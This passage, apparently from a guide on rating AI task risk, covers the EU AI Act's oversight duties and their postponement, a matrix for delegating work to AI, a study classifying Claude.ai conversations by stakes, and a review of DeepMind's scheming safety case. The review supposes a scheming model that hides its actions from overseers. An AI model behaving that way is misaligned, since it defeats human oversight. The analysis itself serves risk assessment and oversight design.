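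Article 14 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment dated 8 July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III. For products under Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Systems on the market by the new dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those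 meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

A dosing program would probably count as a medical device that needs outside inspection, which would make it high-risk. An ordinary route planner wouldn't be high-risk, but one that assigned routes to drivers according to their individual behaviour would come under the employment heading in Annex III. Its C would still be £4,000 unless the assessor counted unfair treatment of drivers as a loss.

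The high-risk category also includes very different systems. Under Article 14, oversight should match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so a provider that knows its system is high-risk still has to work out how severe the harm could be.

### A matrix for delegating work to AI

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, short for Human-AI Integration Framework, proposes rules for teams that share their work with AI. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily somebody can verify the result, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done that kind of task before. A matrix converts the ratings into one of four tiers of autonomy or a ban on using AI. These are six of its seven rows:

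| Task and the AI's record | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to verify, mature record | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to verify, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, moderately easy to verify, established record | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Moderately defined, moderately easy to verify, emerging record | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | No AI |
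| Poorly defined or hard to verify | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | No AI |
| No record | Tier 1 trial | Tier 1 trial | No AI |

At Tier 1, a person does the work with help from the AI. At Tier 2, the AI does it and a person reviews every result before anyone uses it. At Tier 3, staff check a sample of results afterwards, starting at 20%. At Tier 4, the AI works alone within set limits, and staff monitor those limits and audit periodically. At every tier, a named person is accountable for each output.

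A dosing program can't rise above Tier 2, however good its record, so a person reviews every dose. A route planner with an established record and moderately verifiable plans would be at Tier 3, so staff would check one plan in five at first. Only the consequence rating resembles C. The other inputs affect how likely an error is and whether anyone would catch it.

Moving up from Tier 1 to Tier 2 takes at least three work cycles without a critical error, moving from Tier 2 to Tier 3 takes at least five, and moving from Tier 3 to Tier 4 takes at least eight. Eight cycles of 100 outputs each, all flawless, would rule out only error rates above about 1 in 270. That is acceptable because the matrix reserves Tier 4 for tasks with low consequences. Moving down is immediate after a critical error, and any team member can trigger it.

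Bara hasn't tested the framework in a real organisation, and describes the thresholds as reasoned estimates. The matrix also has no row for some cases, such as a well-defined, easily verified task where the AI's record is only emerging, which must be common for teams with a new system.

### Classifying conversations with a language model

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford paper, uses classes to describe what people already ask AI to do. Its percentages for the four tiers exclude the 34% of conversations that had no task to rate. The last column converts these percentages to shares of all 249,834 conversations.

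| Tier | Share of rated conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | 12% | 8% |
| No task to rate | – | 34% |

The conversations took place on Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. None came from Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, so the figures provide little evidence about systems that act on their own.

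A language model assessed each transcript for irreversibility, impact and visibility, which isn't part of C, and then picked a tier. Its instructions contained definitions and examples but no formula for combining the three assessments. The examples of high-stakes work were a regulatory filing, a software release to thousands of users, a contract and a security patch. None involved an injury, which may have led the model to underrate medical questions.

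The checks on this method were weak. For each characteristic, the researchers labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public data set, and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's labels initially matched theirs 56% of the time. They rewrote the model's instructions until all the labels matched, but they tested the new instructions on the same conversations they had used to find the faults. Even if the model had labelled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate could still have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

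They also ran the instructions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and found the labels well spread across the categories. That doesn't show the labels were right, since random labels would be spread even more evenly. Privacy rules prevented them from checking any labels against the Claude.ai conversations, so the 12% is a rough estimate.

If the tiers are roughly right, users are more careful when more is at stake, accepting the AI's output unchanged in 21% of ephemeral conversations but only 13% of high-stakes ones. However, they reworked the output less often in high-stakes conversations (52%) than in consequential ones (60%), and asked for explanations more often. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* warns that oversight may weaken where it matters most. The data don't include any edits users may have made after leaving the chat.

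### Judging a safety case by its criticality

An assessor can also use a criticality class to judge whether an existing safety argument is strong enough. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* does this with the three automotive factors.

They gave severity the highest rating because the possible harms included disruption of Google's services worldwide and attacks on critical infrastructure. They judged exposure substantial even if only Google DeepMind used the model, since the company develops advanced AI itself. They considered controllability doubtful because a scheming model would hide what it was doing, and tired or overtrusting overseers might miss it.

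A criticality rating should describe what happens if the safety case is wrong, so it should be based on the assumption that the model schemes, even when the safety case includes an argument that it can't.

The reviewers concluded that a car or aircraft system with a similar profile would need a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets, several independent kinds of evidence, rigorous verification and an independent assessment. The safety case fell short of this, though they said the whole field generally does too. They didn't calculate a level, and a high rating was almost inevitable for a safety case about severe harm. Their comparison is still useful because it lists missing evidence that the developer could supply.

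### How classes go wrong

Very unequal risks can share a class. Many companies use a *risk matrix*, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of loss along the other. Suppose one cell covers probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and losses from £100,000 to £1 million. The expected loss in that cell can be anything from £100 to £10,000. A matrix can even put two tasks in the wrong order:

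| Task | Probability | Loss | Loss band | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 110 | £900,000 | £100,000 to £1 million | £8,182 |
| B | 1 in 900 | £1,100,000 | £1 million to £10 million | £1,222 |

Both probabilities are in the same band, so B gets the higher rating, although its expected loss is less than a sixth of A's. Classes based on severity alone have a similar fault. Aviation's top class, for example, covers both crashes that kill ten people and crashes that kill 500. An assessor can recognise this problem by checking whether losses vary more within a class than between neighbouring classes, or whether one class contains most of the tasks. Recording the estimated loss next to the class, and using it to rank the tasks within each class, can reduce the problem.

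People also underrate tasks to avoid the duties. The amended EU Act now defines a safety component by the purpose its provider intends, and excludes systems meant only for user assistance, efficiency or convenience. This spares harmless systems from needless duties, but it also gives providers a reason to describe a safety system as a convenience.

Teams can drift the same way without meaning to. In an invented example from Bara, a software team lets the AI draft user documentation at Tier 2, even though it has rated the consequences and verifiability as medium and the AI's record as emerging. No row of the matrix allows more than Tier 1 for those ratings. The draft needs major revision, and the team moves the task down to Tier 1.

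If ratings cluster just below a boundary, assessors are probably adjusting their estimates. For example, 30 tasks might have estimated losses just under a £1 million boundary while only three are just over it. The organisation can ask somebody unaffected by the duties to rate a random sample again without seeing the first ratings. The first ratings are too low if the second ones are usually higher.

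A rating can also become outdated when the system or its permissions change, as when the parcel company replaces its payment script with an agent. Software can check every night for ratings older than the latest change to the system's model, permissions or connections.

The law may not cover such a change. Under the amended EU Act, a significant change in design ends the exemption for older systems. If a hospital starts letting an unchanged program set doses without a pharmacist's approval, it greatly increases the risk but may not have changed the design.

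### When to rate a task again

These events should trigger a new rating:

| Event | What the assessor should check |
|---|---|
| The system gains a permission or connection | Whether it can now cause a larger loss |
| A more capable model replaces the old one | Whether it can now cause harm that takes skill |
| The task reaches new people, such as children | Whether the same error would hurt them more |
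| Volume rises or reviews become less frequent | How much loss could build up before anyone stops it |
| Somebody removes or weakens an outside safeguard | Whether anyone is still certain to prevent the worst outcome |
| A loss or near miss exceeds the recorded worst case | Which outcomes are missing from the list |
| A year passes with none of these | Whether the recorded permissions and uses are still correct |

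Bara's rule for moving between tiers also works for ratings. Any staff member should be able to raise a rating at once, but lowering one should require evidence and a second person's agreement. If the change is planned, the new rating should be set before it happens.
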